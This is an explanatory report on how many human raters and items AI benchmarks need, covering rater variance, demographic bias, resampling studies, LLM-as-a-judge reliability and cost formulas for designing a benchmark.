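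A big lead in average scores can disappear if users take the most common of many answers. A model that is right 60% of the time on every question then does almost as well as one that is right 90% of the time. With enough answers, even a consistent lead of a hundredth of a point becomes statistically significant, so a team has to decide separately how large a difference matters.

Wang's data cover only tests with correct answers. It is still unknown whether prediction noise is also the larger part of the noise on human-rated benchmarks, where people disagree about the right answer.

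## What changes when the same people rate many items

The simulator in *Forest vs Tree* draws every rating independently, as if each came from a different person. In practice, raters work through dozens or hundreds of items, and a strict rater is strict on most of them. In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023), a study of how people judge chatbot conversations, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues had already warned that ratings from the same person are not independent.

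### Ten raters and 1,000 ratings

Take again the team that wants to estimate the share of "toxic" ratings in a collection of comments, where the overall share is 70% and the between-item variance is 0.019. Now suppose that raters differ too. The average person calls 70% of comments toxic, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points from person to person. If the same K people rate all N comments, the variance formula gains a term:

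variance of the average = (between-item variance) / N + (between-rater variance) / K + (remaining variance) / (N × K)

With 100 comments and 10 raters, this comes to 0.019/100 + 0.01/10 + 0.181/1,000 = 0.00137, a standard deviation of 3.7 points. Nearly three quarters of the variance comes from the leanings of those ten people. Other ways of collecting 1,000 ratings do much better or much worse:

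| Who rates what | Standard deviation of the estimated share |
|---|---|
| 1,000 people give one rating each, ten per comment | 2.0 percentage points |
| 100 people rate 10 comments each, ten ratings per comment | 2.2 |
| 10 people rate the same 100 comments | 3.7 |
| 100 people rate 10 comments each, one rating per comment | 1.7 |
| 1 person rates 1,000 comments | 10.1 |

Ten people who rate the same 100 comments provide about as much information as 150 ratings in which no person or comment appears twice. Giving the same ten people 1,000 comments would add 9,000 ratings but reduce the standard deviation only to 3.2 points, because the part that comes from differences between raters depends on the number of people.

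Comparing two models avoids part of this problem, because a rater's harshness cancels out if it lowers both models' scores equally. But some raters tend to favour one model, and that doesn't cancel out. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measurement in AI evaluation, gives the corresponding formula for comparisons, in which the error from this favouritism shrinks only as the number of raters grows.

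Gold ratings easily create such tendencies. Suppose model B calls 100 comments toxic, model A calls them all harmless, and people are evenly split on each one. A strict panel will favour B on all 100. If ten raters each rate every comment and a model's score is the share of ratings it matches, differences in the raters' strictness give B's lead on these comments a standard deviation of about 6 points. All other chance variation in the 1,000 ratings contributes about 3 points.

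### Three ways to resample real ratings

In their May 2026 follow-up, Pandita and colleagues build each simulated benchmark by drawing items and raters with replacement from a real dataset, so the same item or person can come up more than once. Their three schemes differ in how much a rater's leanings carry over from one item to the next.

**S1 samples items and raters across the whole table.** To build a benchmark of 125 conversations with 40 raters, the program draws 125 conversations and then 40 people, and fills the new table with each person's rating of each conversation. If it draws a strict person, that person's ratings appear on all 125 conversations. This requires a dataset in which everyone rated everything, and only DICES qualifies. Statisticians call this resampling a pigeonhole bootstrap, and Homan and colleagues contrasted it with their own method in the companion study.

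**S2 samples raters separately within each item.** The program draws 125 conversations, then draws 40 raters for each one from the people who rated it. A strict rater may be drawn for one conversation and not the next, so individual leanings mostly average out. S2 works for any dataset with several ratings per item, and Pandita and colleagues applied it to DICES, Toxicity and D3code. It is the scheme closest to the original simulator's assumption of independence.

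**S3 samples batches that share raters.** In the Toxicity data, the same people rated all the comments in a batch of 20. For a benchmark of 500 comments, the program draws 25 batches, then 20 comments within each batch, then one set of raters for each batch. A rater's leanings therefore affect up to 20 comments but don't carry over to other batches.

Each D3code rater labelled only 40 of the 4,554 texts, so most pairs of rater and text have no label. Pandita and colleagues ran only S2 on this dataset.

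All three schemes also produce the two models' answers. Each model's answers come from its own new draw of raters on the same items. The program then changes a fraction ε of Model B's answers at random.

### What shared raters do to the budgets

These are the smallest budgets that gave p < 0.05 at ε = 0.3, with the best K in brackets. In this study, mean absolute error compares label distributions, much as total variation does.

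| Dataset and scheme | Accuracy | Mean absolute error | Wins | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES, S2 | 5,000 (K = 40) | 1,000 (K = 40) | 1,000 (K = 100) | 2,500 (K = 100) |
| DICES, S1 | 5,000 (K = 40) | 1,000 (K = 100) | 1,000 (K = 100) | 2,500 (K = 100) |
| Toxicity, S2 | 500 (K = 1) | 500 (K = 9) | 500 (K = 4) | 500 (K = 1) |
| Toxicity, S3 | 2,500 (K = 1) | 1,000 (K = 20) | 2,500 (K = 4) | 2,500 (K = 40) |
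| D3code, S2 | 10,000 (K = 100) | 1,000 (K = 100) | 1,000 (K = 100) | 2,500 (K = 100) |

On DICES, the budgets are the same under S2 and S1, but only because the simulated budgets are widely spaced. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for accuracy is 0.019 under S2 and 0.045 under S1. If the leads follow a bell curve, this weakens the evidence as much as discarding about a third of the ratings would. On Toxicity, the budget for accuracy rises from 500 ratings under S2 to 2,500 under S1.

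Sharing raters also raises the best K for mean absolute error, from 40 to 100 on DICES and from 9 to 20 on Toxicity. The search stopped at 100, so the best value for DICES could be higher. Sharing raters doesn't change the best K for accuracy on either dataset.

The effect is larger when the models are closer. At ε = 0.2, accuracy on DICES needs 25,000 ratings to reach significance under S2 and does not reach it under S1 even with 50,000. For the F1 score, which combines how many of a model's labels are right with how many correct labels it finds, the number of ratings needed on DICES rises from 5,000 to 50,000.

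At ε = 0.3, 1,000 ratings can still be enough on at least one metric, because mean absolute error passes with that budget on DICES under S1 and on Toxicity under S3. At ε = 0.2, none of the eight metrics passes with 1,000 ratings on either dataset once raters carry their leanings across items. The smallest sufficient budget is then 2,500 on both, compared with 1,000 on DICES and 500 on Toxicity under S2. For models this close, Korn and Welty's figure of around 1,000 ratings therefore holds on these datasets only if raters' leanings don't carry over.

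### How far to trust the resampled results

Pandita and colleagues conclude that ignoring raters' behaviour across items makes p-values substantially too low, and they recommend more raters per item. The direction of the effect follows from the variance formula, but its size is much less certain.

Few datasets can support this kind of study because it requires many ratings per item and a permanent identifier for each rater, which public benchmarks often leave out. Pandita and colleagues designed their schemes for DICES and Toxicity, and they acknowledge that datasets in which raters overlap irregularly may need different ones.

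The researchers also call drawing large panels from small groups of people a "sub-optimal proxy" for collecting more ratings. Because the same person can be drawn more than once, a panel of 100 drawn from the 123 raters in DICES contains about 69 different people. *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) reports at least 24 labels per text, and its number of raters implies an average of at most about 38, so a panel of K = 100 reuses most of those labels several times. Toxicity has five ratings per comment, so a panel of 20 uses each rating four times on average. The best K of 20 on Toxicity therefore can't show that 20 different people would do better than ten.

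Reusing people creates a more serious problem on Toxicity, because model A's answers come from the same five people as the gold ratings. With K = 1, there is a one-in-five chance that the program picks the same person for both, in which case model A automatically matches the gold rating. Two different people agree on a simulated Toxicity comment about 63.5% of the time, so the automatic matches raise A's expected accuracy to 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 63.5%, or about 71%. At ε = 0.3, A's lead over B should then be about 6.2 points instead of 4.1, and the follow-up reports 6.1. Because this lead is inflated, the S2 budgets for Toxicity are too low.

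Under S3, the same coincidence can cover a whole batch. One of the models can match the gold rater on all 20 comments, apart from any added noise, because both sets of answers came from the same person. With 2,500 comments in 125 batches, this alone gives the lead a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, while ordinary chance would contribute about 1.2. Some of the fivefold rise in the budget for accuracy must come from this coincidence, which wouldn't happen with real models.

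A check that Pandita and colleagues ran for another purpose supports this explanation. They cut DICES to five raters, treated the result as a complete dataset and repeated the experiments. The p-values then followed much the same pattern as those for Toxicity, and the researchers suggest this may be because both datasets have few raters.

The comparison of S1 and S2 on the full DICES dataset is cleaner, since two random draws from 123 people rarely pick the same person. But it probably overstates the harm from shared raters for two other reasons. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) report in *DICES Dataset* that the DICES team discarded 19 of the 123 raters for poor work, including people who gave every conversation the same label. The follow-up includes all 123, so in S1 each careless rater's habits affect the entire benchmark. The simulated models also take on the leanings of a new panel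 in every repetition, whereas a real model's leanings stay the same.

S1 also can't represent every real design. When K is 1, one person rates the whole benchmark, which is the worst design in the table of ways to collect 1,000 ratings. But a real team can collect one rating per item and still divide the items among 100 people, which is the best design in the table. S1 therefore provides little evidence about whether a team that can spread the work over many people needs more ratings per item.

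### More raters don't correct a biased pool

Hiring more raters reduces the effect of individual biases only if those biases differ in direction. If the pool of raters leans one way, a larger panel reproduces that bias more precisely. As Stanford AIMS Lab puts it, "Bias is not noise", and raters who share a bias can agree closely and still be wrong.

One DICES conversation shows how this can happen. The user proposes looking for a "lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully offers to wait. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues report that 61 of 104 US raters judged the conversation unsafe, including 36% of the 25 White raters and 70% of the 23 Black raters. If those percentages held for larger groups, panels drawn from only one group would have a majority for "unsafe" this often:

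| Panel size | All White raters | All Black raters |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 84% |
| 25 | 7% | 98% |

As raters are added, the two pools become more certain of opposite labels. The researchers chose this conversation as an illustration, so the gap isn't typical of the whole dataset. But they also fitted statistical models to ratings of 1,340 conversations by 252 raters and found that ethnicity and gender act in combination. The effects were particularly strong among South Asian and East Asian women, which an average for all women or all Asian raters would hide.

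The choice between experts and the public can matter even more. Aroyo and colleagues compared the crowd's majority label for each of the 350 conversations with a label from a trust and safety expert, which five other experts had checked. The labels differed on 34% of conversations. The expert said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe" on 30%, and the reverse was true on 4%. Each conversation had 104 raters after the careless ones were removed, so chance can explain only a small part of such a lopsided gap. Adding more public raters would therefore not show a team what its policy experts would decide.

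Demographic groups are a rough guide to these differences. In *D3CODE*, at least 500 people from each of eight world regions rated how offensive English-language comments were. Agreement was low in every region, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. North American raters' agreement was 0.14 with each other and 0.11 with raters from other regions. The figures were 0.14 and 0.10 for Sub-Saharan Africa, and both were 0.09 for the region that includes China. Most of the disagreement was therefore between people in the same region.

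Davani and colleagues also grouped raters by their answers to a questionnaire about moral values. Agreement within these groups ranged from 0.07 to 0.18, a wider range than among regional groups. A panel can match the census on age, gender and region and still have an unusual mix of values.

They list comments on which the regions' majority labels split evenly, such as one about transgender athletes that majorities in four of the eight regions called offensive. These splits are weaker evidence of regional differences than they appear, because some regions may have supplied only three raters per comment and the listed comments had the greatest disagreement out of 4,554. If half the people in every region found a comment offensive, the majority labels from small regional panels would often split four to four by chance.

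A team that knows who its raters are can correct an unbalanced pool by weighting. If two groups are equally common in the population but one supplies 80% of the ratings, giving the other group's ratings four times the weight removes the imbalance. However, 1,000 ratings weighted this way are only as informative as 640 balanced ones. Weighting can't recover the views of a group with no raters or correct for traits that nobody recorded.

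### Whether group differences change which model wins

Raters can disagree about individual items and still rank models the same way. The strongest recent evidence that rankings do differ between raters is *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026). The three work at Prolific, which recruits people for studies. They asked 23,404 people in the US and UK to chat with two anonymous models at once and choose the better one, then used their choices to rank 28 models.

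A model's rank within a group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places for age groups, 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked second among British participants aged 18 to 34 and tenth among those aged 55 and over. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first among older participants in both countries.

These shifts are partly due to chance, because many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable and could easily swap places. But Petrova and colleagues recruited samples of similar size for all their groups, so chance should affect age, politics and ethnicity about equally, and the larger figure for age is probably real. A benchmark rated mostly by young people could put the wrong model first for everyone else, and increasing K would not reveal the problem.

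Other studies found more stable rankings. In *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which covers marketing ideas, ratings of the models were broadly consistent among participants aged 25 to 64. The ratings seemed to shift more among the youngest and oldest participants, but those groups provided only 192 and 97 evaluations, too few to rule out chance.

*Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) found that groups defined by politics, age and gender all ranked models by persuasiveness in nearly the same order, but that every group's ranking differed substantially from one based on formal measures of argument quality. Even a perfectly balanced panel would therefore mislead a team that wanted to know which model argues best, because all the groups responded to something other than argument quality.

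## How many raters current AI evaluations use

The case against three to five raters depends on benchmark makers using that many. Datasets in which several people rate the same items do have roughly three to five raters per item, although datasets of ratings of chatbots' answers often have fewer. But most published benchmarks of language models don't rely on people to score the answers, and the large preference leaderboards collect one vote per comparison.

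### A possible origin of "three to five"

The habit may come partly from *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (Snow, O'Connor and colleagues, 2008), which tested whether workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, could replace expert labellers. The researchers collected ten labels per item for five language tasks. All 21,690 labels cost about $26.

In one task, workers scored 100 news headlines for six emotions and for how positive or negative they were overall. Six experts had already scored the same headlines. Snow and colleagues averaged the scores of one to ten workers and looked for the smallest group whose average correlated with the experts' scores as well as a single expert's did. They needed four workers on average. Two were enough for anger, disgust and sadness, while joy took seven, surprise took nine, and ten were not enough for fear.

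Snow and colleagues found that four workers could replace a single expert, not a panel, and they never recommended using three to five workers. Adding more workers raised the average correlation with the experts across all seven scales, from 0.613 with four workers to 0.694 with ten.

A separate experiment used the labels to train a simple program. On five of the seven scales, the program predicted the scores better when it learned from one worker label per headline than from one expert's labels. Snow and colleagues suggest this was because the workers' labels came from many people with different biases, whereas a single expert's bias affected every headline. Neither experiment tested how many raters it takes to tell two models apart.

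### Rater counts in published datasets

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, give the average number of raters per item for ten datasets:

| Dataset | What people judged | Raters | Raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | which of two chatbot conversations is better | experts | 2.05 |
| 10k Prompts | the quality of prompts | skilled | 2.26 |
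| LGBTeen | emotional support from chatbots for queer youth | experts | 2.91 |
| Framing | how articles frame climate change | skilled | 3.00 |
| SummEval | the quality of machine-written summaries | experts | 3.00 |
| CEBaB-S | the star rating of restaurant reviews | crowd | 3.08 |
| CEBaB-A | sentiment about aspects of a restaurant | crowd | 4.00 |
| WAX | how two words are related | crowd | 5.61 |
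| Lesion | features of skin lesions in images | skilled | 5.96 |
| KiloGram | what abstract shapes look like | crowd | 7.27 |

The median is about three raters per item. MT-Bench, LGBTeen and SummEval are the closest to current AI evaluations because people judged the output of models, and none of them averages more than three. AI evaluations in general probably use fewer raters, because Calderon and colleagues chose only datasets with several raters per item.

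Evaluations with one rater per item are easy to overlook because they can't report agreement between raters. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), a survey of how papers on language technology describe their human raters, covers such evaluations separately in its coding rules. Using one rater per item can be reasonable. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), studies that rated each document once gave consistently more stable results than studies that rated half as many documents twice. This fits Dorner and Hardt's theorem, which favours one label per item.

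Researchers who survey evaluation practice also often rely on one reviewer for most papers. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) assigned one main reviewer to each of 445 articles about benchmarks and had a random 46 reviewed twice as a check. Agreement averaged 0.52 after correction for chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect. For *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), five people coded how 284 papers had used human evaluation. One person coded each batch, with a small overlap between reviewers as a check.

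### Which evaluations need a panel

Human ratings matter when people's judgment defines what is correct, as with safety, toxicity, helpfulness and writing quality. They aren't needed for mathematics problems with known answers or programs that have to pass a set of tests.

Most benchmarks appear to use answers that can be checked. In Bean and colleagues' review of benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024, 81.3% scored at least some answers by exact matching with a correct answer, and 40.7% used only exact matching. Human ratings of the answers were a metric in 13.0% of the benchmarks and the only metric in 1.8%, or about eight benchmarks.

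The 13.0% figure understates how many benchmarks depend on raters. Benchmarks like those in the Google and Rochester Institute of Technology study use exact matching to score accuracy, but their correct answers are raters' opinions. Bean and colleagues also found that only 16.0% of benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, which gives another reason, besides panel size, to doubt a small lead on most benchmarks.

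Among the evaluations that do depend on judgment, the level of agreement varies enormously. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, measured it for 20 datasets with Krippendorff's α, which corrects for chance. It is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between items. The standard Spearman–Brown formula then gives the reliability of the average of K ratings:

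reliability = K × α / (1 + (K − 1) × α)

The last column of this table shows how many raters an item needs, according to the formula, for a reliability of 0.8, a common target in psychological testing.

| Dataset | What people judged | Agreement (α) | Raters needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvAbuse | abuse in conversations with chatbots | 0.72 | 2 |
| SummEval | the quality of machine-written summaries | 0.60 | 3 |
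| 10k Prompts | the quality of prompts | 0.37 | 7 |
| MultiPref | which of two model answers is better | 0.28 | 11 |
| DICES | the safety of chatbot conversations | 0.20 | 16 |
| T2I-DPO | which AI-generated image is better | 0.12 | 30 |

Three to five raters are enough for the first two datasets and too few for the rest. The average of five ratings of a DICES conversation has a reliability of only 0.56. These numbers apply when a team needs a dependable rating of each item, not when it only wants to rank models by accuracy.

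Experts can disagree too. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) examines disagreement among doctors about answers in HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark.

Preference leaderboards such as Arena collect one vote per comparison and use their whole budget of votes on new items. Because the ranking depends on averages of votes, low agreement among voters raises the total number of votes needed but doesn't require several votes on the same pair of answers.

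The total can still be very large. Arena scores models on a scale like the Elo ratings in chess. In November 2026, the top two models were 7 points apart, which means the leader would win about 51% of direct votes between them. Distinguishing 51% from an even split with 80% power would take about 19,000 such votes.

### Language models as judges

Many teams avoid the cost of human ratings by asking a language model to score the answers, a method known as LLM-as-a-judge. In Bean and colleagues' review, 17.1% of benchmarks used it at least in part. In June 2026, Norman, Rivera and Hughes described it in *Reliability without Validity* as the dominant way of evaluating language models.

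A judge model can rate 10,000 answers as easily as 100, but someone has to check its ratings against human ones first, and this check often uses few items and few raters. If a judge agrees with the human majority on 80 of 100 test items, the 95% margin of error on its agreement rate is about 8 points either way, while the models it will later compare may differ by only 2 or 3 points.

A single judge has the same drawback as a single person who rates every comment. If the judge favors long answers, a model that writes them will score higher across the whole benchmark.

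Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges across about 541,000 judgments and concluded that the usual measure, exact-match agreement, systematically overstates how well judges tell good answers from bad. For example, if people approve 90% of the answers, a judge that approves everything will agree with them 90% of the time.

Language models used as judges tend to approve incorrect answers. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from AICET at the National University of Singapore, reports that 14 models recognized more than 96% of correct outputs but caught fewer than 25% of incorrect ones. If a judge's rates were exactly 96% and 25%, and 90% of answers were correct, it would agree with people on about 89% of answers, slightly less than the 90% it would reach by approving everything. Its Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, would be about 0.25.

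This leniency makes models look more alike than they are. If one model is right 80% of the time and another 70%, the judge would approve 91.8% of the first model's answers and 89.7% of the second's, so the 10-point difference shrinks to 2.1 points. If each model answers its own set of questions, detecting the difference would take about ten times as many questions as with perfect judgments. Benchmarks usually have a limited number of human-written questions, so a cheap judge doesn't necessarily make up for needing more of them.

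### The alternative annotator test

There is no standard score at which a model judge becomes good enough to replace people. Calderon and colleagues argue that the model should be compared with an individual human rater, who doesn't always match the majority either. Their alternative annotator test checks whether the model represents a group of raters about as well as one of its own members does. It requires at least three raters and, in most cases, 50 to 100 items, so a team can run it with as few as 150 human ratings.

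1. The raters and the judge model label the same randomly chosen items.
2. The test leaves out one rater. On each item, it calculates the share of the remaining raters whose label matches the model's, and the share whose label matches that of the rater it left out.
3. It counts how often the model does at least as well as that rater, and how often the rater does at least as well as the model. Ties count for both. The two proportions are called advantage probabilities.
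4. A one-sided t-test checks whether the model's probability is significantly higher than the rater's probability minus a margin, ε. This ε is an allowance for the lower cost of the model and has nothing to do with the ε in the simulations of *Forest vs Tree*.
5. The test repeats steps 2 to 4 for every rater and corrects the p-values, because several comparisons create several chances of a false success.
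6. The model passes if it beats at least half of the raters in this sense.

Suppose three crowd workers and a model label 100 comments. The model matches the second and third workers better than the first worker does on 20 comments, worse on 15 and equally well on 65. Ties count for both, so the advantage probabilities are 0.85 for the model and 0.80 for the first worker. Calderon and colleagues recommend a margin of 0.1 for crowd workers, so the model's probability has to be significantly above 0.70. It is, with a p-value of about 0.007, and it remains significant after the correction.

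If the counts are reversed, the model has 0.80 and the worker 0.85. The model has to be significantly above 0.75 to pass, and it fails with a p-value of about 0.20. The recommended margin for experts is 0.2, because their time is expensive. If the same labels had come from experts, the model would only have to be significantly above 0.65, and it would pass. A model can therefore pass the test while doing worse than the experts it replaces, and it has more leeway with experts than with crowd workers.

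Whether a judge passes depends heavily on the margin. In an analysis of four models, Calderon and colleagues found that nearly all of them failed on nearly every dataset when the margin was below 0.05 and passed on nearly every dataset when it was above 0.3. A team that reports a pass without giving the margin leaves out the most important setting.

### Which judges passed

Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on the ten datasets listed earlier. At least one model passed on nine of them with at least one prompt. No model passed on MT-Bench, where the task is to choose the better chatbot conversation. MT-Bench also has the fewest raters per item, 2.05 on average, so leaving one out usually leaves a single person to compare with. Calderon and colleagues warn that a test with two raters lacks a consensus to measure against.

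The results also differed within datasets. On skin lesions, all the models that could process images passed on questions about colour but struggled with those about shape. On SummEval, Mistral's small model passed for consistency, one of four qualities that the raters scored. The raters had given 89% of the summaries the top score for consistency, and Mistral's model was the only one to give it about as often. Across the whole dataset, its scores correlated at just 0.12 with the raters' scores. Calderon and colleagues therefore suggest testing each quality separately and adjusting for lopsided ratings.

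The original test requires the same people to rate all the items, which rules out many crowdsourced datasets. Omar and colleagues' *AltRA-Test*, published in November 2026, removes this requirement. It resamples the items, draws three human ratings of each and replaces one with the model's. The model passes if the mixed panels agree with one another almost as well as the all-human panels. By default, disagreement can rise by at most a tenth. On ConvAbuse, for example, human agreement is 0.72, so disagreement is 0.28 and agreement may fall by at most 0.028.

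Omar and colleagues tested 18 models, including some from 2026, on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning, models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairings (35%). Choosing the best prompt for each pairing raised this to 95 (47%). Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 datasets with at least one kind of prompt. Every model passed on restaurant reviews, but with the step-by-step prompt none passed on Measuring Hate Speech or on a dataset about persuasion.

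On DICES, a dataset of safety ratings, replacing one of three human raters with a model lowered agreement from 0.20 to between 0.06 and 0.16 for ten of the eleven models. Only Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, raised it, to 0.22.

The test seems to work well for tasks with a right answer. One of the 20 datasets consists of photographs whose correct labels are known, and an average person labels 94% of them correctly. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

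Passing the test means much less when people barely agree, because the allowed loss grows with human disagreement. In Omar and colleagues' simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1. They recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. Five of their datasets fall below that level, and most of these contain preferences between the outputs of generative models.

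Both tests favour judges that side with the majority. Calderon and colleagues prove that, when raters choose among categories, a model that always predicts the majority label gets a perfect score on their measure. Omar and colleagues simulated two groups of raters with different views and found that a model that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated. Of the 71 passes on real data, the model made the panel more uniform in 49.

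A judge that passes the test may therefore be suitable for producing a single label per item but still be a poor substitute for the large panels that total variation requires. For such cases, Omar and colleagues offer a stricter version of the test, in which a model fails if it raises agreement too much. They also suggest running the test separately within each group of raters, which requires at least three ratings per item from each group. Anyone using a judge to measure the spread of opinion therefore still needs to collect ratings from larger human panels first.

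### Google's advice on auditing judges

Google published guidance on checking judge models in October 2026. According to *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026), Google recommends that teams measure whether a judge gives the same output the same score each time, compare its decisions with those of human experts using a measure that corrects for chance, and use several judges instead of one.

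Repeated scoring takes little effort and can expose an ambiguous scoring guide, but it can't reveal a consistent bias, such as a judge always preferring the longer answer. Only comparing the judge with people can reveal that kind of error, and the value of the comparison depends on the human ratings. In Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge*, Google tells teams to revise their test cases until their experts agree on what passes, since "Your judge cannot be more aligned than the humans who built it." But if the experts really disagree, this process removes their disagreement before anyone measures the judge.

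Google suggests that evaluations with several judges give each one a single criterion, such as accuracy or tone, so that polished writing doesn't raise the score for everything else. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) provides another reason to do this, because it found that judges are more lenient about a rule when it is part of a longer list. For example, Claude Haiku 5.5 found that a chatbot's advice to give a 10-year-old melatonin broke a rule on regulated advice when it checked that rule alone, but found no violation when it checked the same answer against a full set of rules.

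Google also recommends scoring the same output with at least two different models and comparing the results. Disagreement is a useful warning, but agreement may only mean that the models share the same faults. In *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, Podkopaev (2026) advises giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated. If five judges' errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.8, averaging their scores reduces the error about as much as averaging 1.2 independent judges would.

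## How to choose the number of items and raters for a new benchmark

A team planning a benchmark must first decide whether the score should reflect the raters' majority view or the spread of their opinions. Pandita and colleagues found that the best split between items and raters depended much more on the metric than on the dataset. The team should choose the metric before it sees any scores, because trying several makes it easy to end up with one that a favourite model wins on.

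| What the team wants to know | Metric | How to choose K |
|---|---|---|
| Which model matches the majority label more often | Accuracy | 1 if items are cheap and there are two or three categories, more if items are expensive |
| Which model agrees with more individual ratings | Share of ratings matched | Cost formula below |
| Which model is closer to the spread of opinion overall | Squared distance | Cost formula below |
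| How far each model is from the split on each item | Total variation | Simulation |

The team should then set the smallest score difference worth detecting, based on a practical decision such as how large an improvement would justify replacing the current model. The simulator takes ε as its input, not a score difference, so the team tries values of ε until model A's average lead at K = 1 matches that difference. It then uses the same ε for every design it compares.

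### The pilot

A small pilot with many ratings per item shows how much raters disagree. Suppose 20 people rate each of 50 comments as toxic (1) or not toxic (0). The team calculates the variance of each comment's 20 ratings, then averages the 50 variances. This average, say 0.20, is the within-item variance.

Next, the team calculates the variance of the 50 comment averages, say 0.06. Part of this variance is due to chance, because each average comes from only 20 ratings. That part is 0.20/20 = 0.01, so the between-item variance is 0.06 − 0.01 = 0.05.

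To compare two models, A and B, the team needs the same two variances for A's lead over B. It can estimate them by running two existing models on the pilot comments and scoring each rating +1 if only A matches it, −1 if only B does, and 0 otherwise. Using real models also lets the team see whether they make errors on different items, which the study's artificial noise can't do.

The pilot also tests the instructions and raters, as Dorner and Hardt recommend. It may show that some items need raters with relevant expertise. If the team changes the instructions, it has to discard the pilot ratings but can keep the items.

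### Simulating the designs a team can afford

To compare designs, a team can fit a simulator to its pilot ratings, as Homan and colleagues did with existing datasets.

The researchers' open-source code, the *Variance Estimation Toolkit (VET)*, runs the simulations with two scripts. The first generates human ratings and the answers of two models, typically for 1,000 benchmarks. As input, it needs:

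- a folder for the files
- the type of distribution
- the number of items and of ratings per item
- the number of benchmarks to generate
- the "distortion", which is the ε that makes the second model worse

The second script calculates metrics and p-values from these files. Each line of its settings file describes one run. The script estimates the p-value twice, once from all the simulated benchmarks and once by resampling only the first. Comparing the two estimates shows how far off a significance test on a single real dataset could be.

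The README lists no option for loading pilot ratings or entering prices, so a team has to fit the distribution itself and work out which values of N it can afford. For categorical ratings, it may be easier to resample the pilot ratings, as Pandita and colleagues do in their follow-up. The team should then split each comment's raters into two groups, one for the gold ratings and one for model A's answers, so that no rater is compared with themselves. With 20 raters per comment, each group has ten, which is too few to learn much about panels of 100.

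Some benchmarks have no gold ratings because people rate the models' own answers. For these benchmarks, Homan and colleagues suggest simulating only the ratings that each model receives. The metric could then be the difference between the models' average ratings. People have to rate both models' answers to each item, which doubles the number of ratings.

A design is good enough if it detects the chosen difference in about 80% of simulated runs. But a design with six comments may still rank first in the simulation, so the team also needs to set a minimum number of items. If 5% of comments are sarcastic, six random comments will include no sarcastic ones 74% of the time. The team needs 59 comments for a 95% chance of including at least one, or 299 if only 1% are sarcastic. A benchmark that should cover twelve kinds of harm with 20 examples each needs 240 items, even if fewer would give good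 p-values.

The team can then collect the ratings, spreading them over many people because ratings from the same person aren't independent. It should collect the planned number even if the difference becomes significant earlier, because checking repeatedly and stopping at the first significant result produces too many false positives.

### When items cost money

An extra item may cost much more than the rating it receives. A doctor may have to write a medical question, for example, and a second doctor may have to check it. Let c_i be the cost of creating an item and c_r the cost of one rating. The total cost is then

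C = N × (c_i + K × c_r)

Let B be the between-item variance and W the within-item variance. With independent ratings, the variance of an averaged score is (B + W/K) / N. Replacing N with C / (c_i + K × c_r) and multiplying out gives

variance = (c_i × B + c_r × W + K × c_r × B + c_i × W / K) / C

Only the last two terms in the brackets depend on K. One grows with K and the other shrinks, and their sum is smallest where its slope, c_r × B − c_i × W / K², is zero. The best K is therefore

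K = √((c_i × W) / (c_r × B))

The total budget doesn't appear in the formula, so a team with twice as much money should create twice as many items and keep the same K.

Suppose the team has $10,000, each item costs $40, each rating costs $2, and the variances are the ones from the pilot. The formula gives √(40 × 0.20 / (2 × 0.05)) = √80, or about 9 ratings per item. An item with nine ratings costs $58, so the budget covers 172 items.

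| K | Items at $40 each | Variance of the score | Standard deviation | Standard deviation if items are free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 238 | 0.00105 | 3.2 points | 0.7 points |
| 3 | 217 | 0.00054 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 200 | 0.00045 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| 9 | 172 | 0.00042 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 125 | 0.00048 | 2.2 | 1.5 |

With one rating per item, the variance is 2.5 times as large as with nine, and the team would have to spend about $25,000 to make up for it. With three ratings, the variance is 28% larger than with nine, which would take about $12,800 to offset. With five, the variance is only 7% larger than with nine.

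Because the variance changes little near the best K, a rough pilot is good enough. With 50 comments, the true between-item variance could plausibly be from about 0.026 to 0.074, which would put the estimated K between 7 and 12. If the true value is 0.05, any K in that range gives a variance within 2% of the minimum. At these prices the pilot costs $4,000, but half of that pays for items the benchmark can reuse.

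If items are free, the formula gives K = 0, so the best choice is the minimum of one rating per item. The same $10,000 then pays for one rating for each of 5,000 comments, and spending it on nine ratings per comment instead would make the variance 2.6 times as large. With these variances, one rating per item remains the best choice until an item costs $1, half the price of a rating.

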